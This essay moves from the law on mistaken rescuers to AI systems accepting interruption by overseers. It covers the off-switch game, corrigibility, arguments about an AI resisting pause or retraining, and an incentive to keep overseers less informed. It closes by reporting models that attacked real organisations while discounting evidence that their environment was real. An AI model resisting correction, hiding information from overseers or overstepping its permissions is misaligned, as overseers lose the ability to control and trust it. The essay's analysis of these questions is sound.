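The rescuer may still use force only if the other person would have been entitled to use it, but this is now judged on the facts as the rescuer believes them to be. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-310* explains of a similar provision that a person who forms his belief recklessly or negligently has no defence to crimes that require only recklessness or negligence. A bystander who carelessly mistook the killer for the twin and shot the resident might therefore escape a murder conviction but still be guilty of a lesser homicide.

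Under Section 3.05, if the rescuer knows that the twin could reach complete safety by retreating, the rescuer must also try to get the twin to retreat before killing the resident.

New York later changed its law. The current statute, in the New York State Senate's *Justification; use of physical force in defense of a person*, lets people defend a third person from what they *reasonably* believe to be unlawful force. Young's case would now depend on the question Froessel wanted answered. According to the New York Appellate Digest (2015), the state's highest court has also clarified that someone who joins a fight to help his brother, and had no part in starting it, loses the defence only if he reasonably should have known that his brother started it.

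English criminal law is more lenient still. In the Court of Appeal case *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983), a man named Mason saw a youth snatch a woman's handbag, caught him and knocked him to the ground. Gladstone Williams, who was on a bus, saw only the end of this. He said he saw Mason hitting the youth repeatedly, so he got off and asked Mason what he was doing. Mason told him that he was arresting the youth for mugging a woman, and falsely claimed to be a police officer. When Mason could not produce a warrant card, they fought, and Mason suffered facial injuries and loosened teeth.

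The trial judge told the jury that Williams needed reasonable grounds for believing that Mason was acting unlawfully. The Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction. e-lawresources' *R v Gladstone Williams* quotes Lord Lane's explanation that an unreasonable belief still counts if the defendant really held it. The jury may treat the belief's unreasonableness as a sign that he did not hold it.

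Parliament has since put this rule into a statute, which the High Court discussed in *Oraki v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2018). Police had detained a man's uninsured car, and an officer took hold of his mother's arm to stop her driving it away. She screamed, and her son tried to pull the officer off her. The High Court quashed his conviction for obstructing the officer because he had believed the officer was assaulting his mother. Young lost on similar facts, even though the detectives in his case were in plain clothes and the officer in *Oraki* was in uniform.

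The son was mistaken about the facts, and a mistake about the law would not have helped him. The judges in an earlier case, which the High Court quoted, held that a father who frees his son from custody because he wrongly thinks the arrest is unlawful has no defence unless he believes the son is in imminent danger of injury.

Someone acquitted of a crime may still face a civil claim. The New Law Journal's *Trespass to the person* (2008) reports that in English civil law, a mistaken belief in the need for self-defence must be reasonable, and even a reasonable belief may not be enough.

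| Rule | Reasonable mistake | Honest but unreasonable mistake |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Young*, for assault | Guilty | Guilty |
| New York's current statute | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Model Penal Code | Not guilty | Guilty only of crimes that recklessness or negligence is enough for |
| English criminal law | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| English civil law | Perhaps not liable | Liable |

### What the rules encourage bystanders to do

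The majority in *Young* thought that a more lenient rule "would not be conducive to an orderly society". The older rule does give people a reason to ask questions before they hit anyone, and Young asked none. But once a rescuer has found out all he can, the remaining risk of conviction can only discourage him from helping, because it can't make his judgment more accurate. The rule also can do little to protect plainclothes officers, since a passer-by who doesn't know that they are officers can avoid attacking them only by staying out of all such fights. Froessel similarly objected that the rule deters people from helping fellow citizens who seem to be in imminent danger.

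Requiring a reasonable belief seems to give better incentives. A rescuer has to look and ask as far as time allows, but he is not liable for a reasonable mistake. It is less clear how confident he must be for a jury to find his belief reasonable, though this presumably depends on how much force he uses.

The English criminal rule gives a rescuer less reason to be careful. McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, raises this problem for Ferzan's theory, which holds that defence against a culpable person can be justified even when the defender's beliefs about how much force is needed are unreasonable. In his example, a woman is about to give a man a sharp pinch. He thinks she is trying to kill him, fails to notice that he could walk away, and kills her with a blow meant only to knock her out. McMahan thinks the man is excused if his beliefs were reasonable and culpable if they were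 not, and that the law should encourage people to test such beliefs. An English criminal court might acquit him either way, as long as the jury accepted that he really held his beliefs. The threat of a civil claim gives rescuers some reason to be careful, though probably not much if they have no money.

### The shooting in Salt Lake City

A recent American case involves a different kind of error. On June 14, 2025, volunteers provided security at a "No Kings" protest in Salt Lake City. KSL's *Man ordered to stand trial for shooting, killing of peaceful protester* reports that members of the team testified that they had noticed Arturo Gamboa, thought him suspicious, and learned that he had a gun. Another volunteer, Matthew Scott Alder, then fired three shots. At least one hit Gamboa, and one killed Afa Ah Loo, a 39-year-old fashion designer who was about 160 feet from Alder.

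On October 13, 2026, a judge ordered Alder to stand trial for manslaughter. The judge found enough evidence that he had acted recklessly, but had to draw every inference in the prosecution's favour at that stage. There was evidence that three or four people stood between Alder and Gamboa. Alder has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. His lawyer argues that a bullet aimed at Gamboa may have ricocheted and that Alder was at most negligent, and says Alder will claim self-defence later. The prosecution says the fatal bullet's lack of damage makes a ricochet less likely, though a police officer testified that one was possible. Ah Loo's widow is suing Alder and the organisers, and describes Alder as an untrained volunteer.

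Rules about mistaken rescuers address questions such as whether Gamboa was about to attack anyone. The prosecutor argued that Gamboa's rifle was by his side, which would make an imminent attack less likely, though a rifle can be raised quickly. But Alder could have been right about Gamboa and still been reckless towards people nearby. Under the Model Penal Code, a justification for shooting an attacker is no defence to a charge of recklessly injuring an innocent person. Likewise, a bystander aiming at the resident would have to consider who else was in the house, however sure he was about the man at the door.

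### When the rescuer is right

Suppose the bystander is right that the caller is the twin, and he stops the resident, who has made a reasonable mistake. The bystander does not need a rule that forgives mistakes, but the right to defend people generally applies only against *unlawful* force. The Model Penal Code and New York's statute both use that word, and section 32 of the German Criminal Code similarly requires a present unlawful attack. If the resident commits no crime by shooting, her shot may not be unlawful.

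The answer depends on whether her reasonable mistake justifies the shot or only excuses it. In law, a justified act is permitted, while an excused act is wrong but the person should not be punished for it. The twin and the bystander may use defensive force against an excused shot but not a justified one, because a justified shot is not an unlawful attack.

American codes tend to treat her shot as justified. Section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code makes defensive force "justifiable" when the person using it believes it is necessary, even if she is wrong. The effect on the twin then depends on how the code defines "unlawful force". The *Pennsylvania Crimes Code* includes force for which the attacker has a defence, unless that defence amounts to a "privilege". The Hawaii State Legislature's *General Principles of Justification* instead uses the phrase "not amounting to a justification". Read literally,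 Hawaii's wording seems to protect the resident, because a reasonable belief gives her a justification. "Privilege" is vaguer, so a court could more easily decide that a mistaken defender doesn't have one.

On the literal reading, the bystander is, oddly, legally worse off for knowing more. A passer-by who wrongly takes the resident for a murderer believes her force is unlawful, so he has a defence if he shoots her. The bystander knows she has made a reasonable mistake, so he cannot believe her force is unlawful and has no such defence.

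He might fall back on section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, which permits some otherwise criminal acts when they avoid a greater evil. That would probably cover knocking the gun aside, since a bruise is a much smaller evil than a death, but not obviously killing the resident, since the twin's death is no greater an evil than hers.

German law deals with the problem more directly, by separating whether an act is unlawful from whether the person deserves punishment for it. On the usual view, someone who uses force because she mistakenly believes she is under attack still acts unlawfully. She is not guilty of an intentional crime, but she may be guilty of a negligent one if she should have known better. Because her act is unlawful, the twin may defend himself, and the bystander may defend him. Defensive force does not generally have to be proportionate under German law, but defenders should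 spare a blameless attacker by retreating or using gentler means where they can. Some German scholars disagree and think that an unavoidable mistake makes the attack lawful. The twin and the bystander would then have to rely on the narrower rules about necessity.

English law reaches a similar result less directly. In a criminal trial for assault or murder, the prosecution must prove that the defendant *intended* to use unlawful force. The resident intends only to defend herself, so she is not guilty, but her force was not necessarily lawful. Another passage quoted in *Oraki* comes close to the twin's situation. A court in Northern Ireland had held that nobody may claim self-defence against a police officer who is acting lawfully and using reasonable force. The textbook *Smith and Hogan* suggests that this is too broad. Officers might reasonably mistake an innocent man for a gunman and attack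 him, and *Smith and Hogan* doubts that the law really denies him the right to resist. The High Court did not have to settle the point.

### From legal rules to moral conclusions

These rules do not by themselves settle whether someone acted morally. Young's conviction rested partly on a view about public order, so it does not show that he acted wrongly. The word "justifiable" in a statute does not show that the resident acts rightly, either.

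McMahan gives one reason why the law may rightly permit an act that is morally wrong. Suppose a man reasonably believes that a woman is about to shoot him, but she is an actor in a play and her gun is not loaded. The law should encourage people to defend themselves against real attacks, and it cannot give him different instructions here because he cannot tell that this attack is not real. But the actor is innocent and threatens nobody, so McMahan thinks that killing her is wrong, though fully excused. The only moral guidance available to the man beforehand is that it would be reasonable to shoot. A perspectivist would reply that if shooting is reasonable, it is also permissible. A statute that permits him to shoot does not settle this disagreement, because legislators could adopt it for either reason.

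Criminal and civil courts may also reach different results about the same act. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), a police officer had shot James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed, during a night raid on his flat. At the criminal trial, the judge directed the jury to acquit the officer because the prosecution had no evidence to disprove self-defence. The House of Lords nevertheless let Ashley's family sue for battery. Lord Bingham explained that civil and criminal law serve different ends, so their tests for self-defence need not match.

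The Chief Constable had already admitted that negligence caused the death, and winning the battery claim would not have brought the family any more money. Lord Bingham still found their reasons for pursuing it "readily understandable". The family may have wanted a court to recognise that the shooting itself had wronged Ashley. If even a reasonable mistake were no defence to a battery claim, English civil law would come close to Bruno's view that the twin keeps his right not to be shot, although the resident cannot know he has it.

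## Designing an AI system to accept interruption by better-informed overseers

The agent about to make the mistake could also be an AI system. Suppose a system managing a company's servers is about to delete some old backups, and all its evidence indicates that nobody needs them. An engineer knows that one of them is the only copy of a hospital's patient records, and she tries to stop the deletion. She is the system's overseer, meaning a human with the authority to stop or correct it.

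Developers can decide in advance how an AI system should respond when somebody tries to stop it. One option is to make it defer, which means that it lets the overseer decide whether to proceed and abides by her decision. There is an argument for deference from decision theory that requires no assumptions about rights.

### What deferring is worth

Let U be the value of acting compared with not acting, so that not acting is worth zero. The system does not know U. If it decides alone, it should act only when the expected value of U is positive, and this policy is worth max(E[U], 0). Now suppose the overseer shares the system's aims and knows U. She allows the act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least as much as the system would get by deciding alone, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or zero.

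For example, suppose the deletion is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. If the system goes ahead, the expected value is 9.5 − 5, or 4.5. If it defers, the overseer blocks the deletion if it would be harmful and allows it otherwise, so the expected value is 9.5.

Real overseers make mistakes. If an overseer wrongly stops a fraction f of good acts and misses a fraction m of bad ones, deferring to her is worth 9.5(1 − f) − 5m. Deferring is better than acting alone when 9.5f + 5m is below 5.

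| Good acts she stops (f) | Bad acts she misses (m) | Value of deferring | Value of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 7.55 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 30% | 5.15 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.25 | 4.5 |

About 70 per cent of the acts that the overseer in the second row stops would have been fine. Deferring to her is still much better than acting alone, because preventing one disaster is worth as much as ten good acts. Deferring helps as long as the acts she stops would have been bad *on average*.

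The result also depends on how confident the system is. If it were 99% sure that the deletion was harmless, acting alone would be worth 8.9, slightly more than the 8.71 from deferring to the same overseer.

This reasoning is closely related to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that someone who maximises expected value never expects to lose by looking at more information before choosing, provided that looking uses up nothing she values and that she will respond rationally to what she finds. She can always ignore what she learns, so looking can only add to her options.

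Deferring differs from looking at information, because someone who looks still makes her own choice. In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Kevin Dorst and colleagues worked out when handing over the choice is just as safe. Their condition is that if you learned only that the expert's estimate of some quantity was at least a certain figure, your own estimate would be at least that figure. For example, if the system learned only that the engineer put U at 3 or more, it would have to put U at 3 or more. Dorst and colleagues prove that you meet this condition for every quantity exactly when you would let the expert make any decision for you, using her opinions instead of yours. You can meet it even if the expert doubts her own reliability, a case that was hard to accommodate in earlier theories of deference.

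That standard is demanding because it covers every possible decision. A system that fails to meet it could still do better by deferring on decisions about backups, provided that 9.5f + 5m is below 5.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) brought this argument into research on AI. It addresses the worry that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell, a co-author, put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

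"The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the act and wait; or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.

The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of its other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational and knows what she wants, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the act would be good or bad. The incentive equals the gain the robot expects from the good cases or the loss it expects from the bad ones, whichever is smaller. In the backup example these are 9.5 and 5, so the incentive is 5. The overseer's mistakes can therefore reduce the value of waiting by up to 5 before deferring stops being worthwhile.

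The robot gains from waiting for the human's decision only if that decision carries information. If switch-offs were random, waiting would never be better than the robot's best other option. An earlier proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust the robot's goals so that it would accept being switched off, but this could at best make the robot indifferent to the switch. In the off-switch game, the robot benefits from the switch because it treats the human's decision to use it as evidence.

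The robot's reason to defer also depends on its uncertainty about U. If it is certain of U, it has nothing to learn from the human, and any chance that she will choose badly is a reason not to wait for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

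They then consider a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. She lets an act go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means noisier choices. With the figures for the backups, deferring remains better until β reaches about 54. At that point she would stop about 45 per cent of good deletions and miss about 14 per cent of disastrous ones. So the argument for deferring can hold even when the overseer makes many mistakes, if she notices the worst cases more reliably.

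If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's probability of allowing the act rises with the act's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's choices depend strongly on the act's value. The second is large when the robot strongly favours one option and the human often overrules it. As a system learns more about what people want, σ² shrinks and the system has less reason to wait for them.

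The game assumes that waiting loses no value, which is often false. With a perfect overseer, the system should wait for an answer about the backups only if the delay loses less than 5 units of value. The game also assigns a value of zero to being switched off, but stopping can do damage. If a system is halfway through moving the hospital's records to a new server, cutting its power may lose them. The calculation still works if U measures the difference between finishing and stopping, but the overseer then has to know what stopping would do.

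### When the system and the overseer know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. The engineer probably knows some things that the system doesn't, but the system has read thousands of log files that she has never opened. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extend the game to cases like this in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* They still assume that the human is rational and that both players want the same outcome.

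In their model, if the human sees everything the system sees, the system can always defer without loss, even if neither knows all the facts. If the system sees everything the human sees, it never needs to defer. When each has information the other lacks, always deferring may not be the best policy.

One of their examples also involves deleting files. A woman's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has some code for deleting the files. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which it has. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

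| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code, and can't tell her which type it is.

1. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses.
2. If she has version 2.0, it is worth −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she agrees.
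3. The code therefore runs only in the two version 2.0 cases. Each of the four cases has a probability of a quarter, so the expected value is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking, and asks only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The code runs in every case except the one that crashes the computer, so the expected value is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. This is the best they can do without talking to each other. So an assistant that fully shares her aims will sometimes act without giving her the chance to stop it, even though she is perfectly rational.

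The second policy works better partly because the assistant asks only about modern code, so she can infer from the question which type of code it has.

If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she could run the code only when it would work, and the expected value would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a system able to pass on everything it sees can always defer without loss. When it can pass on only part of what it sees, however, more communication does not always lead to more deference. In some games they construct, allowing the system to send one extra message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. Partial communication lets the two players coordinate on outcomes they could not reach before, and reaching them may require the system to act alone.

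Giving the human more information can have the same effect. A variant has three equally likely versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two types of code. If the woman can see only the first digit, the assistant does best by always asking, which is worth 1. If she can see the full version number, always asking is worth 7/6, but running one type of code without asking is worth 4/3. Better information makes them both better off and makes the assistant ask less often.

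A busy overseer might draw no conclusions from whether the system asks. Giving her more information can then make the outcome worse, even though she and the system still want the same thing. A system that could choose what she saw would therefore sometimes have an incentive to keep her less informed.

These results do not show that a system *should* act without asking. Garber and colleagues point out that the game's values may omit some of what people care about, so a policy that maximises them may not be best overall. In the first example, always asking lowers the payoff by only three-quarters of a unit. If a designer thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the assistant's unsupervised acts would cause a loss of 100 units, she would do better to make it always ask. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often real situations resemble their examples.

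### A confident system that is wrong

The calculation gives a system good reason to defer when it knows that it may be wrong and the overseer is probably right. But a system with misleading evidence may, like the resident, see no reason to doubt itself.

Suppose a harmless deletion of the backups is worth 10, a disastrous one −100 and a stopped one 0. The system is 99.9 per cent confident that the deletion is harmless. The overseer never misses a disaster but wrongly stops 10 per cent of good deletions. By the system's own estimate, acting alone is worth 9.89 and deferring is worth 8.99, so it should go ahead. But its developers may know from experience that it is right only 95 per cent of the time when it is this confident. By their estimate, acting alone is worth 4.5 and deferring is worth 8.55. The developers would therefore want the system to defer in such cases, even though its own estimate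 favours acting alone.

A system that knew its own record could correct its confidence and would then reach the developers' answer. But its evidence about that record may also be misleading, or a flaw in its training may affect its judgement about both the backups and itself. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that programmers' errors can also remove the incentive to accept a shutdown. If programmers misdescribe the range of things people might want, the system can become confident in the wrong goal as it learns, and then see no relevant information in a human's attempt to stop it.

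This is a reason to decide in advance that the system will accept a stop, whether or not its own calculation favours doing so at the time. Developers can still use the calculation when designing the system, with their own estimates of how often the system and the overseers are wrong. Those estimates need evidence about how accurate overseers are.

A fixed policy of this kind will sometimes give worse results than letting the system decide. When the system's 99.9 per cent confidence is fully justified, deferring to this overseer loses 0.9 on average. The developers accept that loss because they can't yet tell the justified cases from the others.

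### Whether the system could have a right to resist

Even if the system's evidence permits the deletion, that does not give it a right not to be stopped, just as the resident's evidence does not oblige the bystander to let her shoot. The resident has a further reason to resist, because on her evidence she may die if she loses the gun. An ordinary AI system has no comparable reason. If the engineer pauses it, the backups remain for a while, and the system can delete them later if she turns out to be mistaken.

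This argument assumes that stopping the system does it little or no harm. Some people doubt this because they think AI systems may have interests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats consciousness and moral rights as questions it has to address, while putting human oversight first.

Even if the system had the same moral status as a person, it would not follow that it may resist a pause. The resident is a person, and the bystander may still knock her gun aside. A pause takes away the system's control over some files, which seems no worse than losing control of one's arm for a moment. So the case for accepting a brief, reversible stop doesn't depend on AI systems lacking interests.

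If the system has a life to lose, permanently deleting it may be comparable to killing a person who has made an honest mistake. An overseer who could pause it would then have no justification for deleting it, because deletion would be unnecessary. On Ferzan's account of liability, the system would also have to be culpable before it could lose its right to life. These limits on what overseers may do apply before the question of resistance comes up.

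The system could reply that it can't tell a pause from the first step towards deletion. The resident has the same problem when a stranger grabs her gun. Developers can partly address this by making a pause safe. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Such a promise helps only if the system has good reason to believe it. Unlike the stranger, who has two seconds, a developer can earn that trust over time.

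Retraining is harder to defend than a pause if the system has interests. *Corrigibility*, the usual word for a system's willingness to accept correction, often covers both. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution* defines it as being willing to let one's creator modify one's preferences, and calls it unnatural because rational agents should want to preserve their preferences. Good's theorem gives such an agent no reason to accept retraining. An overseer who stops an act may serve the system's aims better than the system would, but if the overseer changes those aims, probably nobody will pursue the old ones. The best argument for accepting retraining is that the old aims may be wrong, but a system with the wrong aims might not find that persuasive.

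Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza raise a different objection. They argue that if we create AI systems with a moral status like ours, we should give them self-respect and the freedom to develop values we may not share. A system built never to protect itself, however unjust the threat, would seem to lack self-respect. This is a serious objection to demanding that a person-like system help with its own destruction, but a much weaker one to asking it to stop an act when told to. A conscientious resident would want somebody to push her gun aside, and nobody would think that showed a lack of self-respect.

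The hardest case is one where someone else's life is at stake. Suppose the system is adjusting the oxygen supply in an intensive care unit, and an overseer misreads a display and orders it to stop. If the system is right, obeying will kill a patient. The overseer is now the mistaken agent and the system is the better-informed bystander, so the arguments for letting a bystander block a mistaken shot might also seem to permit the system to block the order.

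The people around an AI system usually cannot check whether it is right about a danger, and a system that overrides its overseers when it is right will also override them when it is sure but wrong. A human bystander has the same problem but acts once, whereas developers may run thousands of copies of a system, all with the same disposition to resist. This supports a rule against resisting, even when resisting would save a patient. It also gives whoever runs the hospital a strong reason to prevent one person's mistake from cutting off a patient's oxygen. The system should at least be able to warn the overseer before it complies, just as a human bystander should try a warning first.

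### What developers ask of their models

Two developers have published rules on interruption, and neither makes the model's acceptance depend on whether the overseer knows more than the model about the act.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character that the company wants Claude to have. In the chapter *Being Broadly Safe*, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over being broadly ethical. This means not actively undermining "appropriately sanctioned humans acting as a check on AI systems", for example when they tell Claude to stop an action. Anthropic explains that this does not require blind obedience, even to Anthropic.

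Claude may disagree, object and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. It does not have to accept that the person stopping it is right about the facts. In this respect, Anthropic asks for less than the deference Dorst and colleagues describe, in which the expert's opinions guide your own. Claude can keep its opinion about the backups as long as it does not touch them.

In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to wait only while it is uncertain, but in its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise oversight whether or not Claude doubts its own judgement. This applies even if Claude has good evidence that resisting would be right and that people would agree if they could see that evidence. Since they cannot see it, Anthropic wants Claude to be a system they can rightly trust on the evidence they do have. Anthropic accepts that this could have real drawbacks.

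Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect. A model may have bad values or mistaken views without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct this. Anthropic thinks a good person in Claude's position would accept this minimal form of oversight during the current period of AI development. On this view, the rule matters because overseers know so little about the model itself. The company expects to allow more autonomy as people find better ways to check whether they can trust a model, so the rule could loosen even if overseers never learned anything more about backups.

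Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that, under the draft, models must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. Users and the businesses that deploy the models cannot override the code's red lines. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

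Microsoft's reason is more about status than about trust. According to Gibson, the core of the code is that people matter more than AI, which must always be subordinate to humanity. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* likewise describes very capable AI that serves people and works within limits, without a high degree of autonomy. On this basis, a model should accept being stopped even if people could verify that its judgement was excellent.

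The difference between the two reasons matters if AI systems turn out to have interests. Someone who thought that a model mattered as much as a person would have to reject Microsoft's starting point but could accept Anthropic's, because we also ask trustworthy people to submit to checks when others can't yet tell that they are trustworthy. Anthropic's reason is more vulnerable in another way, because a model that became convinced that its training had gone well might conclude that the reason no longer applied to it. This is presumably why Anthropic doesn't want the priority to depend on Claude accepting the argument.

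Microsoft's draft also covers delegation and visible reasoning, which the off-switch game leaves out or only touches on. If a model delegates work to other AI systems, they must follow safety limits at least as strict as its own and obey instructions to shut down. Otherwise, the engineer could stop the system she is watching while another one carried on deleting the backups. Models must also make their reasoning visible, and Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the draft bars them from hiding it. This should help overseers decide well. By Garber and colleagues' result, a model that could convey everything it saw would lose nothing by always deferring. But nobody can read everything a model has read, so some of the difficulty would remain.

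Both companies restrict the duty to people with authority, as "authorised" and "appropriately sanctioned" indicate. This protects a model against a thief who wants to switch off a security system, but the person with authority may not be the one with the knowledge. Suppose a hospital clerk with no authority over the system sees its list of deletions and messages it that one of the backups is hers. She cannot order it to stop, but her message is still evidence. Waiting an hour to ask the engineer would do almost no harm, while deleting the only copy of the records is irreversible. The system should wait for the same reason that the resident should hesitate when her brother shouts.

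## Judging whether human overseers are in fact better informed

Anthropic and Microsoft ask their models to accept interruption whether or not the overseer is right. Developers still have to decide how often to consult overseers and how much weight to give their objections. Both decisions depend on how often overseers improve on the decisions they overrule. Most of the evidence comes from courts and hospitals, with some recent evidence from people supervising AI agents.

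### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score based mainly on age and criminal record. The judge also has information the algorithm lacks, so she is like a bystander who has all the agent's evidence and more.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether this extra information helped judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence, and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only those risks. They overruled 12 per cent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of those to detain high-risk ones, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial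 Decisions* (2024).

It is hard to tell whether these judges were right, because nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released the kind of people whom strict judges detained. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not count as inaccurate just for being lenient. For example, they compared a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants with a policy of releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

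On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

All the judges had extra information, but only some of them used it well. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight than the less accurate ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone awaiting trial had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The two groups had similar experience, so a court could not have identified the better judges by seniority. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, note that the study covered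 only 62 judges.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024) analysed a randomised trial of a different risk score. They found, by contrast, that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made cash bail decisions less accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the score recommended cash bail unnecessarily often. Angelova and colleagues' method would not have penalised an algorithm for this, because it holds the release rate fixed. This may explain part of the disagreement, though the courts and algorithms also differed.

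*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial in Utah with 9,855 cases. Judges read the arresting officer's sworn account, which the score did not use. When they could see the score, they set cash bail in 46.1 per cent of all cases despite a recommendation to release the defendant without it. Police rearrested 14.8 per cent of those defendants within two years, compared with 11.8 per cent of the defendants whom both the judge and the score favoured releasing. The judges may have noticed real warning signs in the officers' accounts, or cash bail itself may have made people more likely to offend. Imai and colleagues say these raw rates cannot show how often the judges were right.

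### Doctors and programmers who checked an AI system's work

Overseers seem to do worse when they have no extra information. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI system's diagnosis. They initially disagreed with it in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right 95.9 per cent of the time when they accepted its diagnosis, but 31.7 per cent of the time in the 104 cases where they rejected it.

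When the overseer in the backup example stopped an act, she was right about as rarely, but she was still worth deferring to because a disastrous deletion would do so much harm. If a wrong diagnosis is about equally bad whoever makes it, rejections this inaccurate probably do more harm than good.

Overseers can also fail by accepting wrong suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Some of these cases were probably just difficult, because physicians who could not see the AI's suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations. The difference was not statistically significant.

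In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians information that contradicted an AI. In their first experiment, 105 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients, whom the AI had labelled as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug. The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent recovered without it. The physicians learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, so they could have discovered the mistake.

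The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled "high" and 56 per cent of those labelled "low". At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" patients, when the right answer for both was 50. Following the labels meant that they treated fewer "low" patients and so saw fewer of them recover. They had no medical history or symptoms to go on, which may have made them rely on the labels more than they would in a real clinic.

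Similar problems arise when people supervise AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to supervise an agent that wrote short Python programs. Some programs had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch, and the participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of these 71 programs. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

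Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden defects and beginners 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no difference. People readily noticed defects that made a check fail. They caught half of the hidden defects that came right after such a failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a correct task in between. These numbers are small, but a warning does not seem to keep people alert for long.

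### Models that discounted the evidence around them

In the doorway case, the resident's evidence permits her to shoot. It is much less clear that their evidence permitted what several AI models did in hacking tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In four incidents, they broke into real organisations' systems.

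In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic revised this account in its September 2026 alignment assessment, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also judged the models reckless, because they kept pursuing their tasks even when this could cause harm.

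The clearest evidence comes from an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed the outputs that the model had received, one at a time, to separate copies of it. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions.

At the start, the attacks were probably permissible relative to the evidence, because the instructions were good evidence that the target was simulated, and attacking a simulated company hurts nobody. But as signs accumulated that the internet was real, the attacks became wrong relative to the evidence. They were then permissible at most relative to the model's beliefs, and even this is doubtful, because Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers about what it believed.

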